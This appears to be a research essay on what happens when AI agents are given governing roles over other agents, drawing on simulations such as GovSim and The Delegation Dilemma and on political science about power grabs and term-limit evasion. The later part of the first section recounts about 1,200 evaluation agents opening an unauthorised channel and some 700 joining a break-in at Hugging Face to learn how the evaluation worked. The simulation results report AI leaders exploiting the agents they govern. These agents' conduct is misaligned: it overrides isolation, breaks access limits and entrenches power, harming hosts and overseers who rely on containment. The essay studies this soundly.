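# What institutions AI agents build when they govern other agents

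## Governing roles among AI agents and three levels of authority

Since 2023 researchers have built small artificial societies of AI agents, and some now put one agent in charge of the rest. They cast agents as managers, kings, legislators or voters, give them powers over other agents, and record what happens. The central question is whether agents in authority limit their own power, hold elections and grant rights, or gather control in their own hands. Answering it takes some political science, because a ruler who keeps power may have seized it or may have had no way to give it up.

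An agent here is a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment by sending messages, using tools or making moves in a game. On its own, a language model only continues text. To make it a member of a society, researchers write a prompt, the text the model receives before each decision, which describes who the agent is, how the world works and what the agent should aim for. Because the model retains nothing between calls, they also give it a memory, which is a stored record of past events, and put parts of that record back into the prompt. They list the actions the agent can take. Finally, they write an ordinary program that collects the agents' choices, works out the results, updates the world and starts the next round.

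An agent can write whatever it likes, but only actions that the program recognises change the world. For example, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town whose program blocks any attempt to vote outside the town hall, whatever the agent argues.

### From Smallville to GovSim

This line of work goes back to Smallville, a simulated village. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled it with 25 agents running on an early ChatGPT model and wrote a one-paragraph biography for each. The software recorded every event an agent observed in a time-stamped list. Before each decision, it retrieved the entries that scored highest on recency, relevance to the situation and importance, with importance rated by the model from 1 to 10. The agent then stated its next action in plain English, and a server moved the characters and updated the state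 of objects, such as changing a coffee machine from "idle" to "brewing coffee".

Smallville had a little politics. The researchers planted in one agent's memory that he was running for mayor, and after two days of game time the number of agents who knew had grown from one to eight. Park and colleagues measured how far the news travelled, not what a mayor would do. In another demonstration, a user posing as a second agent's "inner voice" told him to run against the first, and he did. Both ambitions came from people. The village also had rules that nothing enforced. Shops closed around five, for example, but a few agents walked in after closing time.

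A year later, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presented GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, in which agents compete for a shared resource. In the version most often described, five agents running on the same model fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and each ton earns it a thousand dollars. The program removes all the catches at once, and if the requests exceed the stock, it hands out the fish unit by unit at random. It then reveals who caught what, and the agents talk. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. A group survives if it lasts twelve months without the stock falling below 5 tons, at which point it collapses permanently.

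Most groups did not sustain their shared resource. Across the lake and two similar scenarios (a pasture and a polluted river), groups running on the best model, GPT-4o, survived in 53% of runs, while those on weaker models usually emptied the resource in the first month. On the lake alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo groups survived every time. When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly conversation for the four better models, overuse rose by 22%. Those models and their failure rates are long out of date, but *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) still runs its self-government experiment in a GovSim commons.

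The rules of the original lake scenario give no one the power to cap catches or punish overfishing. A Mayor appears in the sample prompts, but only to read out the month's catches.

### Two games about sharing

GovSim is a common-pool resource game, in which several players draw on one stock that renews itself, and whatever one player takes, the others cannot have. If five fishers each take 10 tons from a lake holding 100, the remaining 50 tons double back to 100, and they can repeat this every month indefinitely. If one of them takes 30 tons instead, 20 more than the others, only 30 tons remain, and the lake holds 60 the next month. Because the stock doubles, the group can take at most half without shrinking it, so the safe total falls from 50 tons to 30, or from 10 tons to 6 for each of the five fishers.

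In a public goods game, players contribute to a shared resource, whereas the fishers take from one. Suppose four players get 10 coins each, and each decides how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. If everyone puts in everything, each ends with 20 coins. If three do so and one keeps his coins, the three end with 15 each and the fourth has 25. Each coin a player contributes returns only half a coin to him, so he does better by keeping his money, but if all four do so, they stay at 10. Economists call holding back in this way free-riding. The two games are similar because a fisher who takes less is in effect contributing to everyone's lake, and Piatti and colleagues classify GovSim as a repeated public goods game.

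Rulers have a useful role in both games. They can limit catches, fine free-riders or decide how to split a pot, but they can also use these powers to take the largest share.

### Roles, institutions and checks

A governing role lets one agent make decisions that bind or harm other agents. In GovSim, an agent that could halve another agent's catch would hold such a role, but the Mayor does not because it cannot make decisions of this kind.

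An institution is a lasting rule or office, written or unwritten, that shapes what members of a group may do and what happens if they break the rule. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, follows the economist Douglass North in considering informal norms alongside formal rules, and warns that the practices agents develop among themselves may differ from those their designers intended. In one GovSim prompt, an agent's memory records that the community has agreed on a maximum of 10 tons per person. This is a rule of sorts, although the program does not penalize an agent that breaks it.

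A check is a power to block, review, punish or remove the ruler, held by someone else who can choose whether to use it. Fishers who can vote down a quota have a check. If the program rejects any quota above 50 tons, the ruler faces a limit that no one in the society holds, and does not show restraint by staying below it. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) draws a related distinction between regimentation, which makes a violation impossible by construction, and enforcement, which detects a violation and penalises it. Researchers can observe whether an agent chooses to break a rule only under enforcement, because regimentation makes breaking it impossible.

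### Three levels of authority on one lake

In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock distinguished choosing rules from making choices within them. They argued that people who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on the rules for reaching them, because nobody yet knows how the rules will affect them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, divided the rules themselves into operational, collective-choice and constitutional rules. A similar division into three levels is mostly sufficient for describing the authority of agents in office. An invented example illustrates the levels by adding a sixth agent, the warden, to GovSim's lake.

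At the first level, the warden **decides under fixed rules**. It can only set each fisher's monthly quota, which the program enforces. It can fairly allow all five fishers 10 tons each, or it can favour one with 20 tons and give the other four 7.5 tons each. Both total 50 tons, so the effect on the fish stock is the same. The warden can therefore abuse its power even at this level, but the quotas lapse at the end of the month and it cannot change its own job.

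At the second level it **makes ordinary rules**. The warden can now write a quota law, such as one that limits each fisher to a fifth of half the stock and bars anyone who takes more from fishing the following month. The law binds fishers who join later and stays in force until someone repeals it. The warden might write in an exemption for its favourite. The law does not change who holds the post of warden or who may pass laws.

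At the third level, the warden can change **the rules about who rules and how rules are made**. It might schedule an election for warden every six months and give the post to the winner. Or it might make the post permanent, or require all five votes for a removal, so that one loyal fisher could keep it in office. Political scientists call such moves entrenchment, which means making an office-holder or a rule hard to remove or change.

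Rules of this highest kind form a society's constitution. In AI, "constitution" also means the document a company uses to train a model's character. According to Ghoroghi, the training document shapes the dispositions of one model, while a society's constitution sets what every member may do, whatever its dispositions.

Buchanan and Tullock's hopeful argument applies less well to the warden than to the fishers. A fisher who cannot tell who will be warden next year has good reason to want a warden that the group can remove. An incumbent warden already knows its own position, so it has less reason to want this. For that reason, most of the worry about executive aggrandizement, the step-by-step weakening of checks by a leader already in office, is about the third level.

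Real governing roles can be much more modest. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI shopkeeper sold snacks and trinkets to office staff under an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and ruled on the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently, denying over a hundred and approving about eight times as many. All of this is first-level authority. The third level came up by accident, when the staff voted on a name for the chief executive and the shopkeeper, confused by a prankster, announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job itself. The people running the project, who had held the power of appointment all along, took control back and gave the post to Cash.

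### Reading a missing election

Suppose the warden runs the lake for twelve months and no election takes place. If the program accepts nothing but quotas, the record would look exactly the same for a warden that would gladly face the voters and for one that would never allow it. In the language of probability, the chance of seeing no election is 1 on either hypothesis, the ratio between the two is 1, and the observation moves nobody's estimate in either direction. The reverse case works the same way. If the program itself holds a vote every six months, twelve months of orderly handovers are compatible with a warden that would have cancelled the vote given the chance. Without third-level actions an agent can neither found elections nor abolish them, so the absence of either act says nothing about its wishes. ("Wishes" is shorthand here for what the agent would do if the option were open. It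 implies nothing about an inner life.)

This argument is about outcomes, but a simulation's log also records what agents say and attempt. The warden might ask for an election in the group chat, or attempt one and have the program reject the command. Either would be some evidence, though words are weak evidence from a system built to produce text. The fishers could also hold a poll in the chat and agree to follow the winner, but the warden would still set the quotas, so the poll would count only as long as the warden went along with it.

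Adding the missing action is not enough either. If the prompt mentions that good wardens hold elections, a warden that schedules one may only be following the prompt, much as Smallville's second candidate ran because a user told him to. An agent's choice is informative when nobody suggested it and the agent could have chosen differently.

### Agents that already manage agents

Agents also govern other agents outside simulations, because companies have good commercial reasons to put some agents in charge of others. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, at first gave its agents equal status and let them claim tasks from a shared file. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting for one another. Even with a better file system, the agents had no hierarchy, so they made small, safe changes and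 none took on the hard problems. Cursor then split the roles so that planner agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Fortune (2026) reported in January that hundreds of agents organized this way spent close to a week writing a web browser of more than a million lines of code.

By July 2026 the hierarchy had more roles. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes a neutral agent that settles clashes when two workers edit the same file, and reviewers that audit finished work. Lin also describes a "Field Guide", a folder of advice that only the agents write, whose index the system inserts into every new agent's prompt. The planners and the neutral agent decide under fixed rules. The Field Guide comes close to the second level, since what one agent writes there shapes what later agents do,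 with a line limit as the only constraint. The third level stayed with Cursor's engineers, who created the roles and assigned the models to them. The design gave the planners no evident way to extend their power, so their good behaviour does not show that they accept limits on it.

There is a strong incentive to adopt such arrangements. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave 23 hard mathematics problems to the same model under different forms of organisation. Independent agents solved 35% (roughly 8 problems), a team of four solved 57% (13), and a phased organisation solved 78% (18). In the phased organisation, agents explored alternative lines of reasoning and a team checked each promising answer. The gap is large, but the exact figures deserve some caution because there were so few problems. Long unsupervised runs may still be the exception in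 everyday use. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production completed at most ten steps before a human stepped in.

Agents can also organise without anyone asking them to. In July 2026 about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel, Törnberg recounts, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it, dividing up tasks and developing shared conventions. About 700 then joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the evaluation worked. The agents could coordinate because an agent can do whatever the surrounding software permits, including things its designers didn't intend. On a live computer network, unlike in a simulated lake, the designers may discover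 that an action is possible only after an agent has taken it.

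## How political science tells power grabs from accepted limits

Political scientists have long had to judge whether a ruler still in office has broken the limits on the job or kept within them. Sudden power grabs are easy to identify. In a coup, soldiers or other members of the state elite illegally oust the sitting executive. In a self-coup, an elected president suspends the constitution and takes power all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Self-coups have become rare. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) counted five in the 1990s but found that only one democracy, Niger, had one between 2000 and 2013.

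Executive aggrandizement, Bermeo's term for an elected leader gradually weakening the checks on their power, has become more common. The leader stays in office and makes the changes through legal channels, such as a referendum or a legislature whose majority supports the leader. For Bermeo, the defining feature is that each change either passes some sort of vote or is legally decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the people.

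### Why each step can look lawful

Courts are a common target. In 2010 Turkish voters approved two dozen constitutional changes that, among other things, let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the body that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts. Turkey's government also used defamation laws and powers to block websites against the media. In Ecuador, President Rafael Correa's side changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats. Ecuador's legislature voted in 2015 to abolish presidential term limits. Bermeo treats the tilting of elections as a separate kind of backsliding that often accompanies executive aggrandizement.

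Any one of these steps could be innocent. Established democracies often rewrite their electoral laws, and the institutions under attack may need reform. Some of the Turkish measures, for instance, weakened military and civilian elites who had poor democratic credentials themselves. It is therefore hard to prove a bad purpose from a single step. The order of the steps is more informative, because an early step may remove whoever could have stopped a later one.

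El Salvador's 1983 constitution, for example, had six provisions against presidents staying on, as Olmedo (2025) recounts in *From Term Limits to No Limits*. One of them prohibited amending the ban. Nayib Bukele won the presidency in 2019 for a term due to end in 2024.

- **May 2021.** The legislature dismissed every judge of the Constitutional Chamber and appointed replacements the same day.
- **September 2021.** The new judges ruled that a sitting president could run again, on the argument that the ban covered only the previous president. Bukele ran, won and began a second term in June 2024.
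- **April 2024 to January 2025.** Until then, two successive legislatures had to approve any constitutional amendment. Two successive legislatures now used this procedure to abolish it, so that one would be enough in future.
- **July 2025.** The legislature voted 57 to 3 for indefinite re-election. It also lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and abolished the second round of voting. The whole process took under four hours.

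International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025) adds that the legislature cut Bukele's current term short, which brought the next election forward to 2027.

Two of these steps were probably unlawful. Olmedo argues that the 2021 appointments skipped the constitution's selection procedure, and that the 2025 vote changed a rule that the new amendment procedure still protected. But the country no longer had an independent court to rule on this. Bukele was also popular, with 67.3% of Salvadorans reporting some or a lot of confidence in the president, although 57.9% thought people could suffer for criticising him or the government.

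The concept applies to an agent leader only if there are checks for it to weaken. If a prompt gives a simulated king absolute power from the first round and the king keeps it, the king may be a tyrant, but it has not dismantled any checks.

### How often presidents try to stay

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examines what presidents did when they reached their term limits, which happened 234 times in 106 countries between 2000 and 2018. Presidents made 60 attempts to get around the limits, and about two-thirds succeeded.

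| Main strategy | Attempts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 33% |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 100% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% |

The reported rates are somewhat uncertain. Versteeg and colleagues write that about a third of presidents tried to stay past their term limits, or about half excluding the strongest democracies. But 60 out of 234 is 26%, the figure Little and Meng (2024) give for the same data in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*. They also count 34 successes, whereas a two-thirds success rate implies 40. Either way, most presidents left without seriously trying to stay, and Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton (2011) found in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* that leaders of consolidated democracies respect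 term limits remarkably often.

None of the 60 attempts to get around term limits involved ignoring the constitution outright. All 16 attempts to abolish term limits by amendment succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add a term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because the most powerful presidents ask for the most. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court to halt an attempt, and courts had some part in 30% of the successes. When presidents failed, it was mostly because of widespread popular resistance.

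A leader who tries to seize power and fails has therefore not shown restraint, though incompetence can look like it. *Democracy in Trouble*, which compares democracies that survived such leaders with similar ones that did not, attributes survival largely to the leaders' own mistakes. An agent that ends a simulation with little power may likewise have played badly.

### Why a ruler might accept limits

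Political scientists explain in several ways why rulers accept limits, and each explanation depends on the ruler having a particular incentive. A simulated agent can have an incentive only if it has a goal from its prompt, or something like a goal from its training, and the program ties that goal to what other agents do.

The first explanation is that limits make a government's promises credible, which can make it richer. A ruler who can break any promise finds it hard to borrow money, because lenders know that nobody can make the ruler repay. In a 1989 article, Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that England's kings had this problem until the revolution of 1688 gave Parliament firm control over the crown's finances. Lenders then became much more willing to lend, and government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Ginsburg and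 colleagues see term limits in a related way, as a country's advance commitment not to keep a popular leader.

For this to work, the ruler must need something that its subjects can withhold. The warden on the simulated lake needs nothing from the five fishers. It would have a reason to limit its own power if it depended on a tax that the fishers could refuse to pay, or if they could move to another lake.

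In a 2012 book, Milan Svolik found that insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. In Svolik's explanation, a dictator has to share power with allies, who need some way to see whether the dictator is keeping to the deal. Councils, parties and term limits help with this. A term limit also reassures ambitious allies that they will get a chance at the top job without plotting a coup, as Versteeg and colleagues explain. For the deal to hold, the dictator must believe that the allies can overthrow him and will notice if he cheats. In a simulation, the allies can easily notice cheating because the program can announce what everyone did, as GovSim does with the catches. They can overthrow the ruler only if the researchers included an action for it.

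Adam Przeworski, who described democracy as a system in which governing parties lose elections, argued that the losers obey because they may win next time. Suppose a term as warden is worth 10 points, and a warden has just lost an election. If it steps down, it has a 40% chance of winning the next one, worth 4 points on average. If it refuses, it has a 50% chance of holding on, worth 5 points on average, but it loses 3 points by fighting, which leaves 2. It does better to step down. But if the simulation ends before another election, stepping down is worth nothing and refusing is still worth 2, so it does better to refuse.

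To comply, the loser needs a chance to compete again and must stand to lose something by resisting. Dixon and Landau (2020) similarly argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to comply with term limits if they have to leave only temporarily, because they may come back. A simulated agent has this incentive only if the run is long enough for it to compete again and the agent's goal covers those later rounds.

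Weingast returned to the question in 1997 with an explanation based on coordination among subjects. Suppose it takes four of the five fishers to remove the warden, and fishers who join a failed attempt lose a month's catch. The warden cuts two fishers' quotas and gives the difference to the other three. The two victims can't remove it on their own, and the other three profit from staying quiet. The warden is safe unless the fishers agree beforehand, perhaps in a written constitution, on what a warden may not do, and expect one another to act when it breaks those limits, including the fishers it has not yet harmed.

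The term-limit data fit this quite well. Popular resistance stopped more presidents than courts did, and a term limit is an unusually clear line because anyone can count a president's terms. The warden will be deterred only if it expects the fishers to act together. Agents running on the same model might find this easier than people do, because they are likely to reason alike, though that is a guess. They would still need a vote or some other way to remove the warden.

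Many simulated rulers will have none of these incentives. If one limits itself anyway, something else must explain it, perhaps its training or a hint in the prompt.

### Paper constitutions and elections without turnover

Written rules are weak evidence that a ruler accepts limits, because rulers who accept very few limits also write rules. Between 1946 and 2008, 93% of autocracies had constitutions, according to figures that Versteeg and colleagues collect, and autocrats had a legislature 85% of the time. China's constitution guarantees free speech, but the government routinely violates that clause and has never amended it. When Xi Jinping wanted to stay beyond ten years, however, the government amended the term limit. Everyone can see when a government breaks a clear rule, so clear rules are harder to ignore than vague promises.

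Elections can also do little to check a ruling party. Mexico held multiparty presidential elections from 1938 to 2000, and all eleven presidents in that period came from the same party. Little and Meng's *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* cites research showing that autocracies with parties, legislatures and courts even last longer than other autocracies, partly because rulers use these bodies to win over opponents and to monitor or repress them.

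The same rule can serve opposite purposes. Correa's side removed term limits in Ecuador so that the president could run again, while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey as part of centralising authority. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) uses this contrast to argue against treating the presence of term limits as a measure of democracy. A constitution written by a ruling agent deserves the same caution, because it shows only that the agent can produce the text, which is expected of a language model.

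### Expert judgement or observable events

If written rules are a poor guide, researchers need another way to measure how far a ruler has gone in seizing power. Political scientists disagree about how to do this even for countries. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, relies heavily on country experts to rate factors such as press freedom and the independence of election officials. Its scores have shown a modest global decline in democracy over roughly the past decade.

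Little and Meng suspected that some of this decline came from the experts becoming harsher, perhaps because of constant news about threats to democracy. So they looked at measures that require less judgement, starting with how often governing parties lose elections. Governing parties lost almost no elections in the early nineteenth century and about a third in the 2000s, and the rate has not clearly fallen since. Attempts to evade term limits had not become more common either. Governments jailed more journalists, but fewer journalists were murdered. Little and Meng accept that leaders may have switched to subtler methods, but argue that if those methods worked, incumbents should be winning more often than before, which is not happening.

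Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom help run V-Dem, replied that simple indicators miss much of what matters. V-Dem's measures of elections had declined least, while those of free expression and civil society were among those that had declined most, as one would expect if leaders now avoid crude fraud. They also pointed out that supposedly objective data involve judgement. In one election dataset, two coders working on the same cases agreed 83% of the time on average. And a measure can be perfectly repeatable but useless. If a country counted as democratic whenever its name contained the word "democratic", everyone would classify countries the same way, but they would all classify North Korea as a democracy.

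A third group, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024), tried to settle the matter in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*. They used only observable features to predict the existing democracy scores and did find backsliding. Little and Meng replied that the trend was almost identical to their own and well within the margin of error.

*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025), by Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, tested the bias claim directly by surveying 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom believed that global democracy had declined. Half of them had to think about the global trend before rating the democratic trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means worse, their average rating was 0.31, against 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Oddly, thinking about the global trend did make them gloomier about local restaurants, by a statistically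 significant margin (0.63 against 0.71). This is some reassurance about the experts, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. It also can't show whether years of bad news gradually changed their standards, which was Little and Meng's actual worry.

My interpretation of the dispute doesn't belong in a table of scores, but the two kinds of measure clearly capture different things.

In its 2026 release, V-Dem scored the United States at 0.57 on its liberal democracy index for 2025, down from 0.75 the year before. Yet the governing party had lost the 2024 presidential election and handed over power, which is a good sign if democracy is measured by counting incumbents' defeats.

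Researchers who study agents face a similar choice. They can ask a person or another language model to read the log and rate how authoritarian the ruler was, or they can count events such as vetoes, removals and lost votes. Democratic Erosion (2025), an academic consortium, recommends event data for showing in detail how erosion and resistance play out, and simulations suit this method because their programs can record every action. Choosing which events to count is harder. An election is easy to count, but like the word "democratic" in a country's name, it may not show that the ruler's power is limited.

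### Five questions for an experiment

The following questions mostly ask about powers and events, so two readers of the same log should usually agree on the answers.

1. **Who can remove the ruler?** The answer should name the agents, the number of votes they need, and whether the program carries out the result.
2. **Who can block the ruler's decisions?** It also matters who appoints the blockers and who can dismiss them.
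3. **Can the ruler change the rules on removal and blocking?** If it can't, the experiment can show neither executive aggrandizement nor a choice to refrain from it.
4. **Do members keep protections against the ruler?** Examples are a minimum catch that the ruler cannot touch, or the option to leave. As with free speech in China, a protection is worth little if nobody can enforce it.
5. **Do the limits ever bind?** The best evidence is an occasion on which the ruler tried to do something, another agent stopped it, and the ruler complied although it could have resisted. A ruler that loses an election and leaves when it could have stayed also counts.

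For each answer, one should also note whether the ruler or the experimenter brought it about.

In a hypothetical case for scoring the warden, five fishers elect it every six months, and four of them can remove it at any time. Each fisher has a guaranteed minimum catch. The program lets the warden create offices, fill them, and change the rules on elections and removal. In month three, the warden creates a court that can strike down quotas and appoints all three judges. In month six, it postpones the election by three months, citing low fish stocks.

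| Question | At the start | After month six |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove it? | Voters every six months, or four fishers at any time | Four fishers at any time; the regular election is late |
| Who can block it? | Nobody | Three judges, all chosen by the warden |
| Can it change these rules? | Yes | Yes, and it has created a court and moved an election |
| Do members keep protections? | A guaranteed minimum catch | Unchanged |
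| Do the limits ever bind? | Untested | Not yet; the warden postponed the first test |

A new institution can be part of a power grab, so counting institutions could give the warden too much credit for adding the lake's first court. Senegal's president Abdoulaye Wade did something similar to the warden between 2006 and 2008. In Bermeo's account, he created an upper house dominated by presidential appointees and tampered with the electoral calendar. The warden's postponement is more worrying than the court because it weakens a limit that already existed. In the term-limit data, all three presidents who relied mainly on delaying an election stayed in office.

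Some evidence also favours the warden. It did not abolish the fishers' removal vote, the most direct threat to its position, although it could have. Low stocks may be a real emergency, and the delay has an end date. If the program allows only the warden to appoint judges, the warden could not have created an independent court, and creating any court may have been a concession. But if the warden could have let the fishers choose the judges, its decision to appoint all three looks worse. Researchers could check both the emergency and the appointments by rerunning the simulation with healthy fish stocks and a clear option to let the fishers choose judges.

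The warden's conduct so far is consistent with early executive aggrandizement but does not establish it. Month nine will provide more evidence. If the warden holds the election, loses and leaves when it could have postponed again, a limit will have constrained it for the first time. The resemblance to El Salvador will be hard to dismiss if the warden postpones again and its judges approve.

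## How agents gain followers and what makes them lose them

Some rulers, unlike the warden on the simulated lake, depend on their followers. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) built a game in which agents choose whom to follow and a leader is penalized, sometimes very slightly, for each follower it loses.

Every agent owes a fee of 1 point per round. It can pay this alone or join a group that pays a single fee and splits it equally. One member of each group, the centre, makes the decisions. The others, its delegates, each lose a further 3/5 of a point per round for giving up control. The centre can also exploit any of its delegates, taking 2/5 of a point per round from each one it exploits.

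Membership is fixed during each epoch, which lasts five rounds. When an epoch ends, exploited delegates leave, other delegates may leave, and free agents can join a group, stay alone or volunteer to become a centre. The game has a 99% chance of continuing after every round, so the agents never know which round will be the last.

A centre has authority only at the first level, so it cannot lengthen the epoch, forbid members to leave or ban rival centres. The game can therefore show whether rulers exploit their members, but not whether they would engage in executive aggrandizement.

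### The smallest group worth joining

An agent on its own loses 1 point per round. In a group of m members, counting the centre, a delegate that nobody exploits loses 1/m of a point for its share of the fee and 3/5 of a point for the loss of control. Joining is worthwhile if 1/m + 3/5 is no more than 1. This requires m to be at least 2.5, so the smallest group worth joining has three members.

In a pair, the delegate would lose 1.1 points, which is more than it loses alone. In a group of three it loses about 0.93, and in a group of thirty about 0.63. A delegate always loses less in a larger group, provided that the centre doesn't exploit it. An exploited delegate in a group of m loses 1/m + 3/5 + 2/5, which is more than 1 for any group size, so it would always have done better alone.

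### The largest group that exit can protect

Suppose a centre exploits one delegate for a whole epoch of five rounds. It gains 0.4 points per round, but each later round is slightly less likely to happen, so the expected gain is 0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴), or about 1.96 points.

When the delegate leaves a group of m members, the centre's share of the fee rises from 1/m to 1/(m − 1), an increase of 1/(m(m − 1)) per round. In a group of three, the share rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but in a group of thirty it rises only from 1/30 to 1/29.

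If nobody replaces the delegate, the centre takes this extra loss in every remaining round. The game has about a 95.1% chance of reaching the sixth round, and from any round it lasts 100 rounds on average, so the centre can expect to take the loss about 95.1 times. Exit deters exploitation as long as 95.1/(m(m − 1)) is at least 1.96, which means m(m − 1) can be at most about 48.5. The largest group that meets this condition has seven members, since m(m − 1) is 42 for seven and 56 for eight.

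| Members, with the centre | Delegate's cost per round without exploitation | Centre's expected gain from exploiting one delegate | Centre's expected loss when it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.96 | 47.55 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.96 | 15.85 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

For a fee κ, a loss of control ℓ, a gain from exploitation d, a continuation probability δ and a lock-in of L rounds, the two general conditions are m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ) and m(m − 1) ≤ κδᴸ/(d(1 − δᴸ)). If an exploited delegate might not notice and leave, the right side of the second condition is multiplied by the probability that it does. The centre cannot avoid the limit by exploiting several delegates at once, because it loses more with each departure as the group shrinks.

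So groups of three to seven are both worth joining and small enough that being able to leave protects their members. Thirty agents need between five and ten centres to divide into such groups. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call an arrangement with several centres polycentric, a term from the literature on local government. They show that such an arrangement is possible, but do not show that agents will find it or stay in it.

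The upper limit depends heavily on how easily members can leave. If exploited delegates noticed and left only a quarter of the time, the limit would fall from seven members to four. It would be three with a lock-in of twenty rounds and sixteen with a lock-in of one. A ruler that could rewrite the rules would therefore profit from making its members wait longer before leaving.

### Thirty agents and their centres

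Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then had AI agents play the game. They ran five matched pairs of simulations. Each simulation had 30 GPT-6 Luna agents and lasted 20 epochs, or 100 rounds. In one simulation of each pair, a randomly chosen agent began as the centre of a group that contained every agent. In the other, all the agents began free, the program picked one centre at random from those that volunteered, and the rest decided whether to join it. Both simulations then followed the same rules and used the same random draws.

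All ten simulations became polycentric at some point, meaning that at least two groups of three to seven members existed side by side. This happened in 117 of the 200 epochs, but no stable system emerged. Groups grew because larger groups split the fee among more members. Centres exploited their delegates, the delegates left, and new groups formed around the same centres or different ones. Some groups reached fourteen members, twice the theoretical limit.

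| | One centre at the start | All agents free at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs with at least two groups of 3–7 | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Agents' time spent in groups of 3–7 | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Delegates' time under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the surplus | 104.4% | 91.9% |

The count of 117 makes the societies look more orderly than they were. An epoch could qualify with only two groups of three among thirty agents, and agents spent only about a quarter of their time in groups of the right size. A group of the right size could also have an exploitative centre. Delegates were exploited for roughly half of the time they spent under a centre, even though every exploited delegate left at the next opportunity.

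The rules also slowed the spread of authority by letting at most one volunteer become a centre at the end of each epoch. The agents started with no centres, so they needed at least five epochs to reach the five that the theory requires.

### How centres took more than everything

The surplus is what agents gain from being in groups compared with each paying the full fee alone. In one round, a group of ten pays a total fee of 1 point instead of 10, which saves 9 points, but the nine delegates lose 5.4 points by giving up control. The surplus is therefore 3.6 points. If the centre exploits nobody, it gains 0.9 points and the delegates share the other 2.7.

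If the centre now exploits seven of the nine, 2.8 points move to the centre, which then has 3.7, while the delegates as a group have lost 0.1. The surplus is still 3.6, so the centre has taken about 103% of it. A share above 100% means the centre has kept everything the group gained and left the delegates, taken together, worse off than if they had never joined.

In the simulations that began with one centre, centres took 104.4%, and the delegates lost overall in four of the five. When all agents began free, centres took 91.9%, and the delegates gained slightly overall in all five. There are only five pairs of simulations, but the difference is in the same direction as the difference in exploitation rates.

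Exploitation accounts for only part of the centres' 91.9% share. Because the loss of control reduces only the delegates' payoffs, the centre gets 36% of the surplus in a group of seven and 83% in a group of three without exploiting anyone. In a pair, the delegate would be better off not joining, even with an honest centre. The 91.9% is therefore best compared with what honest centres would have received in groups of the same sizes.

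### The same decisions given to a stronger model

All these agents ran on Luna, which OpenAI released in September 2026 alongside the more capable GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes both as cheaper and faster than its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026) lists Luna at a twentieth of Sol's price in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared Luna and Sol by giving Sol decisions that Luna had faced in the simulations, with the same rules, options and memory. Sol did not see Luna's choices, and its answers did not affect the simulations.

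The models were about equally willing to lead. Across 4,551 decisions on whether to volunteer, Luna volunteered 96.5% of the time and Sol 99.2%. They differed more in how they used the position. In 1,988 decisions made as a centre, Luna began exploiting at least one more delegate in 31.8% of cases and Sol in 41.8%. Only Sol did so in 440 of these cases, but the reported rates imply that only Luna did in about 240 others.

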